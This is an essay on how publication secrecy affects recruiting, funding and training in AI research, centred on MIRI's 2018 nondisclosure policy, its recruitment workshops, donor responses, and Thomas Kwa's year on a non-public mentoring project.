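Apple could afford to pay more, but it still gave up some secrecy to hire researchers. That is fairly good evidence that its managers thought money alone would not be enough. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because the announcements didn't include hiring figures from before and after the change. Secrecy also may not have been the only obstacle, since Cult of Mac mentions reports that some AI students avoided Apple because its privacy policy kept it from collecting the customer data they wanted to work with.

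### How leading laboratories recruit now

Leading laboratories now publish less than they used to but still hire many researchers. DeepMind, for example, has a six-month embargo on some papers. Pay is the most visible reason researchers still join these laboratories. PhDs in corporate research can earn up to five times a professor's salary, which averages $155,000, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Fortune also cited reports that Meta was offering some experienced researchers seven- and eight-figure sums.

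Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. The share of researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% by 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. Researchers who moved to industry went on to publish less and patent more.

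Many researchers will evidently accept jobs with higher pay and less publishing. But the study doesn't show how much of the extra pay compensates them for publishing less and how much reflects their value to the company. It also identifies researchers through their publications, so it misses anyone who has worked in secret from the start.

Companies that publish little still benefit from published papers when they hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, followed 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university. A laboratory can therefore restrict its own staff's papers and still choose recruits by the papers they wrote elsewhere. If every employer restricted publication, they would all have much less evidence for judging candidates.

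Ford (2026) suggests in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that access may draw researchers to AI companies more than money does. Ford reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median pay of American professors in economics, philosophy or political science. Frazier (2026), writing with the economist Bharat Chandar in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, says that company staff can use models months ahead of anything the public has, and that AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day worked by the median researcher. Chandar and Frazier chose to stay at Stanford and the University of Texas, but have watched friends and colleagues leave for the companies.

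Access also gives safety researchers a chance to change the models. Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of large models, chose Anthropic over a university or non-profit post partly because he could influence the design of leading models before their release. In *Career update*, he adds two reasons that also don't depend on publishing: he is better at technical work than at advising others, and he could leave a company after two months without harming anyone else.

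Resources have long influenced where alignment researchers work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that in the early 2010s DeepMind offered people interested in alignment more resources, research time and prestige than universities could, along with freedom to choose their topics. Work on large models usually depends most on computing power, which few universities can buy on a scale close to that of AI companies.

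Safety teams' promises to candidates about publishing are harder to document than their salaries. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a guide for people considering these jobs, describes publication as useful but not essential. Published work may improve safety at every leading laboratory, but unpublished work can still make the employer's own models safer. The guide describes success as closer to improving safety than to getting papers into conferences.

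*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that most unpublished safety work stays inside companies for mundane reasons, such as the time it takes to write up and the small size of many results. It also warns that a company may hold back important findings for publicity, marketing or regulatory reasons. A new recruit can reasonably expect some of their work to be published, but that expectation is much weaker than a right to publish. Even a company that sincerely intends to publish can tighten its review after the recruit has joined.

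### Does easy hiring show that secrecy is harmless?

The leading laboratories' success disproves the strong claim that good researchers won't work for an employer that restricts publishing. But these laboratories pay extraordinarily well, and Stern's result suggests that secretive employers can hire well if they pay enough. They might recruit even more successfully, or for less money, if they published more. DeepMind's falling share of European hires fits that possibility, though rivals' money could explain it just as well.

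The leading laboratories also aren't fully closed. Ford describes their staff as surprisingly open for now, even in criticising their employers, but expects some topics to stay off limits. A researcher who can publish some papers and works for a well-known employer gives up much less than one who joins an obscure institute and publishes nothing.

Sutskever's email suggests how both can be true. In 2016 OpenAI was a new non-profit with no products or reputation, so openness was one of the few things it could offer researchers that a richer rival might not. Ten years later it can offer money and access to unreleased models instead. A small alignment non-profit today is more like OpenAI in 2016.

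Such a non-profit can't match pay of five times the average professor's salary. That is $775,000, so ten researchers would cost $7.75 million a year, more than the $6 million MIRI spent in total in 2019, by Larks's figures. The non-profit can rent some computing power, but it needs a company's permission to use that company's unreleased models, and it has no models of its own to make safer before release.

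An institute that forbids publishing may have more success offering excellent colleagues and the freedom to choose one's own projects, which cost less. In Stern's data, jobs with these benefits also paid less, which suggests that scientists will give up money for them too. The institute could also look for people who already share its worries about dangerous results. MIRI tried roughly this after 2018, so its hiring is a closer test of the approach than anything from Apple or OpenAI.

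Universities can offer the same freedom, and can also let researchers publish, which the leading laboratories increasingly restrict. A university group can't match the laboratories' pay, and if it adopted a strict nondisclosure norm, it would give up one of its few advantages over them.

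## What happened when MIRI stopped publishing by default?

MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in November 2018 and came close to its hiring target a year later. It also lost some small donors, and in 2020 it gave up on the main project it had kept private. MIRI's record is the fullest of any alignment organisation's because it listed the costs it expected in advance and kept publishing figures on staff and donations.

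### Why MIRI kept its research private

For years MIRI had worked on Agent Foundations, a mathematical programme about how a system can make good decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 it added experimental research that needed programmers. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors. It wanted methods that would produce AI systems people could understand and control.

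Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the goal of both programmes as "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He thought it was very hard to predict what else such work might lead to, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but never faster. Soares thought that if alignment research turned out like that, MIRI should share it as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but machine learning grew out of it. An alignment result of that kind might help people build powerful AI years later, and MIRI might not know for a long time which kind of result it had.

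Soares also thought publishing would do little good for the time being. Machine learning researchers had no practical use for MIRI's earlier theories, and people who had read its papers often misunderstood why it had written them. Writing papers also took time away from research, which MIRI believed was urgent.

The least familiar argument for the policy was that secrecy would help researchers think. Soares and others at MIRI had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might be dangerous, because they would have to work out the consequences before discussing them. MIRI tried retreats and dedicated rooms where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a long approval process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and that their brainstorming went further. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its safety only if someone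 wanted to release it.

A commenter with knowledge of biosecurity recognised the problem from that field. But the evidence for nondisclosure consists of researchers' impressions of their own thinking, and Soares was defending a decision that MIRI had already made. Researchers can feel more creative working in private but produce no better results, and Soares offered no comparison of results.

### The costs MIRI expected

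Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about openness in AI. MIRI did not expect it to be cheap. Soares listed five costs:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, since it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's ideas.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
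- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved their money.
- Keeping secrets would take effort and cause social friction.

Soares planned to work hard on recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders. He expected MIRI to face the other three drawbacks more or less in full, but still predicted that the policy would speed up its research overall. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier, and that it could do so now because money was less tight and outreach mattered less to its plans.

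MIRI planned to make up for the missing papers by meeting potential recruits. It invited programmers to talk to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who helped with recruiting, or to attend a workshop, and it offered some of them grants to take time off and retrain. Mathematicians could apply for a summer fellowship or an internship. Applications were already rising. MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 for 30 places on that summer's fellows programme, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017.

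### Hiring sped up

In December 2017, before it announced the policy, MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). By November 2018, near the halfway point, its research team had grown by only two, and MIRI called the goal "doable (though ambitious)" (MIRI, 2018). By December 2019 the team had grown by eight, and a ninth recruit was due in February, which would bring it to 20 people, including one on a six-month trial (MIRI, 2019).

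About six of the eight additions came in the year after the announcement, so secrecy didn't stop MIRI from hiring. Soares predicted only that it would make hiring harder. It may still have done so, since several other things were making hiring easier at the same time and could have hidden the effect.

The biggest change was probably in the work itself. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes the newer research as much easier to hire for than Agent Foundations, which had needed mathematicians with very particular tastes. MIRI could now use good programmers, who didn't need a doctorate, research experience or a background in machine learning. Donors were also unexpectedly generous in 2017, and MIRI spent part of the extra money on recruiting more widely. It was willing to pay excellent candidates whatever salary they needed.

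In 2017 MIRI estimated that it would spend $3.5 million in 2019 if it met its hiring goal. It fell slightly short of the goal but spent about $6 million. Some of the extra spending may reflect the cost of recruiting people who can't read its research, but MIRI had started paying for a broader search before it announced the policy, so the figures can't show how much.

The recruits also had less to lose than the young scientists in the labour studies. Jeremy Schlatter had been a software engineer at Google and OpenAI, and Edward Kmett was already famous among users of Haskell, the programming language MIRI used for much of its code. A programmer with experience can usually find another job by passing a technical interview, without having published any papers. Not all the recruits were so established, though; Seraphina Nix was just finishing a degree in mathematics.

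MIRI hired Agent Foundations researchers much more slowly. It advised candidates to discuss alignment problems with its staff on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and generally chose people it had got to know there or at its events. It therefore still judged mathematicians partly by their public writing, even though it published little of its own research.

### Workshops in place of papers

Most of MIRI's recruits and people on job trials came through AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI's page advertising the workshops, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, describes a mixture of CFAR's thinking tools and discussions of AI forecasts and technical problems, held at a house in Bodega Bay, California. The workshops were free and lasted four and a half days. Participants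 got in only if Shlegeris thought they were probably good enough for a technical job at MIRI.

MIRI held eight workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Anna Salamon, CFAR's president and a MIRI board member, put the usual attendance at about 15. That makes roughly 120 participants in 2019, for about six additions to MIRI's research team. Recruiting was only one purpose, and some participants went on to other AI safety organisations, but the workshops were still a very labour-intensive way to hire compared with publishing a paper, which can reach thousands of potential applicants without further work from its author.

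In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur Milchior describes the process from an applicant's side. Milchior, a logician, applied in 2019 after reading a post by Shlegeris that encouraged software engineers to apply. He took an online quiz, had two hour-long calls with a MIRI researcher and spent two days on a programming task, for which MIRI paid him well. MIRI then flew him to a workshop. He still had no idea what he would do at MIRI if he got the job, and hoped to find out.

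When Milchior asked what a person could do about alignment, one staff member suggested reading the forums and writing down any ideas he had. Some workshop exercises required participants to work on a personal problem. Milchior's main problem was that he needed a job, and the people helping him with it were also deciding whether to hire him. MIRI turned him down half a week after the workshop.

Shlegeris replied that Milchior was a very good programmer who knew too little about AI safety, and that inviting him had been a gamble. Shlegeris also believed he told applicants an unusual amount about where they stood. Milchior was confused partly because of the secrecy, but also because he had only skimmed many of MIRI's published articles and was not convinced that AI was so dangerous. Participants without a job at stake probably had an easier time, and Milchior enjoyed much of the workshop.

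His account suggests that the workshops, as a substitute for papers, helped MIRI evaluate researchers more than they helped researchers evaluate MIRI. MIRI had predicted that it would have trouble evaluating researchers, and the workshops dealt with that fairly well, because staff had four and a half days to watch a candidate argue, ask questions and get along with people. The candidate could judge the staff and the culture, but not the research they would be joining.

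Kmett, by then one of MIRI's best-known recruits, said in the same discussion that he very much liked working there. He mostly worked "around the edges" of its private projects. He explained that some of what he wanted to do would not work in private because he needed a lot more outside feedback. Soares had given him the freedom to work that way.

### Who was allowed to publish

MIRI made a formal exception to its nondisclosure policy for Evan Hubinger, who joined in late 2019 after an internship at OpenAI working with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Hubinger announced that his research would remain public by default, and that MIRI had agreed this was reasonable for his agenda. He would still check each result for possible harm, but would try to publish anything that didn't seem to pose a meaningful risk. He wanted to keep collaborating with people at OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere,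 and thought this required sharing his work.

Soares replied that if everyone on a research programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. He saw the policy as protection for researchers who felt uneasy about publishing. He thought people in machine learning were under so much social pressure to publish that they often decided too quickly that a result was safe. By his account, the policy was closer to a default than a ban. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, has described secrecy there much less favourably.

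Hubinger was in a good position to ask for an exception. He was lead author on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about AI systems that develop goals their designers didn't intend. MIRI counted the paper among its most important publications of the year. An unknown graduate with no other offers might have found it harder to ask.

In 2020, Evan Hubinger published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He also mentored two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu, who both posted their own work. MIRI (2020) also highlighted public work by Scott Garrabrant on a new mathematical description of agents, and by Vanessa Kosoy on how to reason when none of the hypotheses being considered is quite right. But it warned that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

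Outsiders could therefore build on some of MIRI's ideas, but they learned little from its private attempts, including its failures. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some research areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or how it had turned out. Researchers elsewhere risked spending months on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned. In 2018, Soares had mentioned duplicated effort as a drawback of delay, but he was mainly thinking of other people rediscovering MIRI's successes.

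### Small donors left and a large one stayed

MIRI's year-end appeals to the public raised much less after 2017.

| Year-end appeal | Raised | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | over 250 |

The fall in donations to MIRI's 2018 fundraiser had little to do with secrecy. MIRI had announced its nondisclosure policy only days before the fundraiser began, and almost as many people gave as the year before, but they gave less. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) points to the sharp drop in cryptocurrency prices since 2017, when some supporters had become rich enough to make very large gifts.

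MIRI's 2019 fundraiser ended well short of its $1 million target, according to its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), and the number of donors dropped by roughly a quarter. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* names the nondisclosure policy as one reason for the decline. Several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy, or that without more published research they couldn't compare MIRI with other places to give. Larks had the same objection that winter.

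MIRI also blamed cryptocurrency prices and a change in American tax law. Both had already affected the 2018 appeal, so they explain the first fall better than the second. Donors may have taken time to react to the tax change, and some may have thought that MIRI had enough money. Even so, this is the best-supported of MIRI's five predictions, because the people whose behaviour changed gave secrecy as their reason.

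MIRI tried to show donors that its private work was productive. In December 2019 Soares reported "steady progress", though slower than he had expected. As an example, he described realising that order theory, a branch of mathematics about rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He admitted that this was extremely abstract. The example might have encouraged donors who already trusted Soares, but sceptics had no way to check it.

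Large funders more than replaced the lost donations. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2.65 million over two years in 2019 and another of $7.7 million in 2020. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy (nearly 70% of the total), $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, and it held no year-end appeal. A large funder can spend days talking to an institute's staff, which someone giving $500 can't. But an institute that gets most of its income from one funder is in trouble if that funder changes its mind, and so are its researchers if they have no public record to help them find other jobs.

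### The main private project fails

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the private research Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus. They also thought they were moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether they had carried the research out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong.

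Soares did not mention secrecy as a possible cause, though it could have contributed to two of the causes he did mention, since outside critics sometimes spot a flawed theory or a bad plan early. But MIRI had a team of about 20, several of whom were working on other things, and it was trying to replace the method behind nearly all modern AI. Most such projects would fail no matter how many people read the drafts. MIRI reported the failure without the technical details, so outsiders couldn't work out which explanation was right.

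The COVID-19 pandemic complicates the story less than one might expect, because it may have helped MIRI notice sooner that its private project had failed. Staff left the Berkeley office in March 2020, and many moved to rural areas, where they lived and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that many of them liked this surprisingly well, and that they were running more decisive experiments and changing direction faster. Its biggest change of direction was to give up on the private project.

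MIRI's hiring almost stopped during the pandemic. In 2019 it had expected to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Viktoriya, who applied for a software engineering post in February 2020, eventually impressed Shlegeris by working through exercises in the proof-checking language Lean. Two months later he told her that MIRI wasn't hiring because of the pandemic. MIRI promised to get back in touch and, by her account, never did. Salamon said in 2021 that MIRI could no longer run the in-person internships it had often used to start people off, and that some research programmes were regrouping before they hired again. She knew of three recent hires, all for specialised roles.

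MIRI had the same nondisclosure policy in 2019, when it was hiring quickly, and in 2021, when it was barely hiring, so the policy alone can't explain the difference. It may have made MIRI more vulnerable, though, since an institute that recruits through workshops and internships has few other ways to recruit when people can't meet. By 2023 MIRI was no longer planning any workshops.

### Where the researchers went

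Some people who had worked on the private project left MIRI at the end of 2020, as it moved away from research that particularly suited them. MIRI didn't say who they were or where they were going, so comparing the careers of its public and non-public researchers would leave out many of the people most relevant to the comparison.

Hubinger stayed at MIRI for three years, then joined Anthropic as a safety researcher in early 2023. He remained a MIRI research associate, apparently unpaid. He wanted to be closer to the most advanced models, and had recently worked with Anthropic on a paper. Because his research was public, Anthropic had plenty of it to read and a chance to work with him before hiring him. Asked what MIRI should do differently, he said it should hire more people, because its standards for new researchers were too high. Such high standards would have limited MIRI's growth under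 any publication policy.

Shlegeris did non-public technical work at MIRI and left in 2020. He then helped found Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit that MIRI supported by helping to set up a shared office. Secrecy evidently didn't ruin his prospects, but his case was unusual because he spent about half his time at MIRI on recruitment and outreach, including teaching at workshops, giving talks and answering questions online. In a 2019 online Q&A, he warned that he couldn't answer many questions about his technical work because it wasn't public. Hundreds of people in the field got to know him anyway. A colleague who only wrote private Haskell code would have had far fewer contacts.

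In 2025 Shlegeris described his decision to join a non-public project at MIRI when he was 23 as "a really risky thing to do for your epistemics", meaning for one's ability to form accurate beliefs. Someone who can't discuss their work with outsiders may not notice mistakes they share with their colleagues. Shlegeris said that he and MIRI had both known about the risk at the time, and that MIRI had made some effort to reduce it. He brought it up in an argument about whether people should work at Anthropic, as an example of a risk that it can be sensible to take.

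### Demski's account

Abram Demski worked on Agent Foundations, the more public side of MIRI's research. He had written widely read posts and, with Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to the field's central problems. But he also did secret work at MIRI, and in 2024 he wrote that it had left him feeling somewhat burned out.

Demski found it hard to see how secret research would ever do any good. The idea at MIRI was always that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secret research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback public research gets. He noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Soares had predicted the opposite in 2018, and both men were judging from their own experience at MIRI.

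These are two separate complaints. MIRI had predicted the loss of feedback, but its list of expected drawbacks didn't include the lack of a clear route from a private result to a safer world. Soares had written that MIRI's findings would eventually have to reach the people building AI, but he left open when and how. A researcher who withholds a small result loses the chance to see whether anyone uses it, and may wait years without knowing whether the work mattered.

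Demski wrote this shortly after losing his job. In 2023, MIRI had decided that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that governments and the public had become more willing to listen. It prioritized policy and communications, and in 2024 it closed the Agent Foundations team, which was the one with the stronger public record. The nondisclosure policy was not the reason for the closure.

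That record helped Demski afterwards. He hadn't yet secured a grant, so he asked readers to support him through Patreon. Someone soon signed up for $500 a month, the highest level he offered. Another supporter said that reading Demski's work over the years had influenced their own research, and urged others to contribute. Demski didn't expect Patreon to become his main income, but a researcher whose work had all been private could not have asked strangers for money on the strength of that work. He planned to write more in public and to open some of his research calls to anyone who wanted to listen, although he said this might depend on his next employer.

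### Donors were still asking in 2025

At the end of 2025, MIRI held its first public fundraiser in six years. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, one reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. The reader understood that MIRI withheld most of its work because it considered the work dangerous. They wrote that this might be acceptable to large private funders but was a poor way to raise money from the public. They suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say how many hours they took and whether they were still running.

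Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that people made too much of the secrecy. He said MIRI didn't publish full lists of its work because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of the secrecy, which it had adopted years earlier out of fear of speeding up AI. It therefore appealed to donors who were happy to fund a series of long shots, and Sabien said those who wanted a specific product should give less. He thought the research push had been the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing.

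The reader wasn't satisfied and replied that other charities also change direction often, but still explain which projects succeeded and what that shows about the team. Sabien named some successes, including the Agent Foundations research and a recent book about the dangers of AI, but couldn't offer a way for outsiders to predict how future projects would go.

If Sabien was right, ending the nondisclosure policy would not have answered the reader's questions, but donors couldn't easily tell that from outside. Once an institute has a reputation for secrecy, people may blame the policy for any gap in its reporting, even one caused by a lack of time or a dislike of paperwork.

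MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that the appeal raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That was only 56% of the target but more than any earlier appeal had raised. By then MIRI's best-known work was a book that anyone could buy, and public concern about AI had grown enormously. Both probably helped, so the result doesn't show that donors had come to accept secret research.

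### How much of this was due to the policy

MIRI's records show the policy's effect on small donors fairly clearly, because several donors explained their decisions. Demski and Kmett, who were well placed to judge, reported that researchers missed out on feedback, but there is no measure of how much this slowed progress. Recruitment figures rose, but MIRI also made its jobs easier to fill and spent heavily on recruiting in the same period, so the policy's own effect is unclear.

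The policy's timing makes these effects harder to separate. MIRI stopped publishing by default when it had plenty of money and needed programmers more than mathematicians, which is when secrecy should do the least harm. An institute that adopted the same policy with six months of savings and a need for established academics could expect a worse result. MIRI had also lost more research staff than usual in 2017, before it announced the policy, so there is no obvious baseline for judging the departures.

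As with the company laboratories, most of the detailed first-hand accounts come from people who had already left when they wrote them. These people include Demski, Shlegeris, Taylor and Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later MIRI project.

MIRI's experience shows that a small non-profit can forbid publication by default and still nearly double its research team in two years, if it has money and is willing to meet candidates one at a time. But this one case can't show how many more people MIRI would have hired, or how good they would have been, if it had kept publishing. The policy may have most affected people who never applied because they had never read anything that made them want to, and nobody has counted them.

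## How do newcomers learn from research they cannot read?

Someone who has never read an institute's research misses the chance to apply there and most of what beginners normally take from papers, including a problem to work on. Authors tend to say what they left unsolved, and some publish long lists of open questions.

Beginners also copy methods. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asks people who want to train with him to spend about ten hours investigating a neural network and then present something interesting. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the MATS fellowship, described this test in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. An outsider can attempt it only because others have published tools and explained how to use them. Papers also name their authors, so beginners know whom to write to. Reports of failed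 approaches save beginners time too, but researchers write fewer of them.

A mentor can teach all of this in private, but a paper reaches far more people. In late 2025 MATS staff interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reports that the main bottleneck for technical organisations was a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had money to hire. When an institute stops publishing, more of the teaching therefore falls to senior staff, who have the least time for it.

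### The circle of trust and access

Secrecy can shut a newcomer out completely. An institute shows its private work only to people it trusts, and it decides whom to trust mainly by what they have done. But newcomers can't do much on the institute's problems until they have seen the private work, so they have little chance to earn that trust.

Trust matters a great deal in open research too. The people MATS interviewed said they learned more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. But a newcomer in an open field can at least publish something that persuades a mentor to take them on, and the mentor can vouch for them later.

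Every way into a secretive group has drawbacks. A newcomer can first build a public record on another topic, but this may take years and show little about their ability to work on the group's own topic. The group can test candidates itself, as MIRI did at its workshops, but this takes a lot of staff time. Members can also bring in people they already know, but this doesn't help newcomers who have no connections inside the group.

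### A year in an information bubble

Soares's next group of students came in through a personal connection. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a written dialogue in which several members of the group look back on the project. As Soares remembered it, Vivek Hebbar had shown him some attempts to think concretely about the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Soares wasn't persuaded by the arguments but thought they were more concrete than most. Hebbar suggested that Soares mentor him and some of his friends. Soares was happy to pay them but reluctant to give them much of his time, and they settled on occasional meetings.

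Thomas Kwa worked on the project from September 2022 to September 2023, with Hebbar, Peter Barnett and later three others. Soares talked to them for about four hours a day, one week in six. None of them had much research experience.

Soares kept most of his detailed ideas about AI from his own students because he thought the ideas were close to others that could make AI more powerful. According to Kwa, Soares reasoned that students who were good at research could do good work without these ideas, and that their chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. The students could not share what he did tell them outside an "info bubble" without his approval, but they could share their own ideas as they saw fit.

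In practice, they struggled to tell which ideas were their own. The point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea they had might have come partly from him. Before sharing an idea, they would have needed a long conversation about which other ideas it came from. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything.

The team usually dropped a line of research after a few days to a few months, and Kwa was disappointed with the results. He thought the team had been too cautious about sharing its work. Since it was stuck, it probably had little that was dangerous, and outside advice would have been especially valuable. He also thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so the team could have worked in public until it got impressive results, then gone private. One reader objected that early public work can give away information about later results.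 Kwa agreed in theory, but said that researchers in the field don't act on everything they could deduce, and that holding back the first impressive paper probably matters most.

Kwa's best evidence is a conversation with Buck Shlegeris near the end of the project. Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them earlier. One was that the team's ideas were too similar to other computer scientists' ideas for the team to expect many easy discoveries.

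His teammates were less critical. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, found the rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life. Barnett was disappointed by the lack of progress but thought he had gained a picture of the alignment problem that he couldn't have got from MIRI's public work. Hebbar was still pursuing a direction he credited to Soares's mentoring.

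A good mentor can evidently teach things that papers don't, even under restrictions. The project's failure is weak evidence against secrecy, because the topic was very hard, the team was inexperienced, and its members often had trouble understanding Soares. Kwa thought full access to Soares's ideas would probably have helped, but he wasn't sure.

The restrictions also made the retrospective less useful to the next group of beginners. When Kwa tried to explain how to turn a vague confusion into a research problem, he left things out because he didn't know how much Soares would want him to share.

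Kwa's year on the nondisclosed project didn't end his career, and he had new public work within about a year of leaving. He did interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, according to METR's page *Thomas Kwa*. ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas* lists him as first author of NeurIPS conference papers in both 2024 and 2025.

### How dangerous were the ideas?

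The team feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work. A reader called this an extraordinary belief and asked for evidence, and Kwa replied with a rough calculation.

He estimated a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for building AI. MIRI had invented original theories before, and several of the team felt they had learned a lot. If it was useful, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading with a careful team, and a 50% chance if the team talked to lots of people without publishing. The harm requires the idea to be useful and to spread, so the two chances multiply. Earlier in the project, when he was more confident in the methods, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%.

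| Chance that the ideas were useful | Harm if the team was careful | Harm if it talked widely |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Kwa's later view) | 2.25% | 7.5% |
| 45% (his earlier view) | 6.75% | 22.5% |

The danger was therefore about 2% to 8% on his later view and about 7% to 23% on his earlier one. Kwa said the fear was probably wrong but not extraordinary, and stressed that all the numbers were very rough.

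Even a careful team runs some risk, so the risk added by talking widely is the difference between the two columns, which is about 5 percentage points on Kwa's later view. If the harm would be as bad as a success would be good, talking widely would have to raise the team's chance of success by more than 5 points to be worthwhile. A team that starts with a 2% chance would have to more than triple it. If the harm would be only a tenth as bad, half a point would be enough. Kwa similarly worried that his own inexperienced team might have little chance of a big success but a real chance of doing damage.

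Soares thought this exchange misdescribed both his beliefs and his rules. He thought some of his ideas might speed up AI, but he wasn't confident that any particular one would work, since most ideas don't. He also said that he had made the information-sharing agreement with Hebbar, and that the other members' privacy obligations were to Hebbar and his judgement, not to Soares. He had tried to explain this to the whole team several times but perhaps hadn't made it clear.

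Kwa wrote that keeping Soares's ideas private was a condition of working with him. Kwa then added that Soares had demanded this in only a couple of cases, and that the team had usually preferred to ask him. The team may have followed a stricter rule than Soares intended. Juniors can easily make this mistake because they depend on their mentor's goodwill and can't judge for themselves which ideas are dangerous.

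### Sharing only with trusted researchers

A LessWrong post proposed a much broader rule, under which trusted alignment researchers would share ideas and results about AI only with each other, in private. Its author argued that far more people are trying to build powerful AI than to align it, and have far more resources, so a published idea will usually help the builders more. In the author's view, anyone thinking of publishing should ask whether the work helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. The author admitted that there was no system for sharing research privately, but said that until one existed, people should keep their ideas to themselves, and anyone who found that too hard should stop thinking about AI.

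One reader asked how people could establish themselves as researchers if they never contributed in public. The proposal does not adequately address this. Newcomers aren't yet trusted, so they can neither publish nor join the private conversation.

Another reply suggests that the rule is also least necessary for newcomers. Leading companies keep so much secret that outsiders struggle to know what is new and tend to overestimate the novelty of their own ideas. Someone too scared to investigate an idea may keep believing it is better than it is. Another researcher added that it is hard to think of anything that helps capabilities much, and hard to get anyone to act on it without strong evidence or a reputation for being right, both of which beginners usually lack.

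A third critic compared the sizes of the two groups, assuming that people building AI outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that both groups are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to building AI, progress there would speed up by less than 10%. If they stopped publishing instead, safety research would slow by 50%, though the critic only supposed that figure. The post's author objected that safety research can help capabilities disproportionately to its size, and gave the example of OpenAI's training on human feedback, which the critic doubted.

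Commenters also disagreed about whether a trusted circle could grow. One thought that any group large enough to compete with the AI companies would attract spies, while one split into small compartments would be too intellectually dead to solve the problem. Another proposed restricted posts, open only to members whom an existing member had endorsed. This would make leaks easier to trace, but it would also build the trusted circle, and its control over access, into the software.

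The author later described the post's aim more modestly, saying it was meant to get people to weigh the effects of publishing because some weren't doing so enough. Newcomers can follow that advice and still publish most of their work.

### Failures that nobody wrote up

The critic who complained that outsiders didn't know what MIRI had tried noted that Yudkowsky had called some published papers failures. But as far as the critic knew, neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI had explained in detail what went wrong. MIRI staff did describe broader mistakes in planning and method, but that was of limited use to someone choosing a technical problem.

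The critic also worried that outsiders would trust MIRI's judgement blindly, or keep quiet about an unusual idea because they assumed MIRI had already tried it in secret. For a beginner, keeping quiet can be worse than repeating MIRI's failures. Repeating a failed experiment at least teaches them how to run one, but if they never suggest the idea, they learn nothing from it and nobody has a reason to notice them.

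Gillen had the opposite experience with work that MIRI had published. He was trying to design a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing the meaning of its goals. Barnett pointed out that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence, and fixing that led to the problem of how an agent can reason about its own future planning. Gillen found that this problem was one of the reasons MIRI had worked on logical induction. Because that work was public, he could see how it related to his own.

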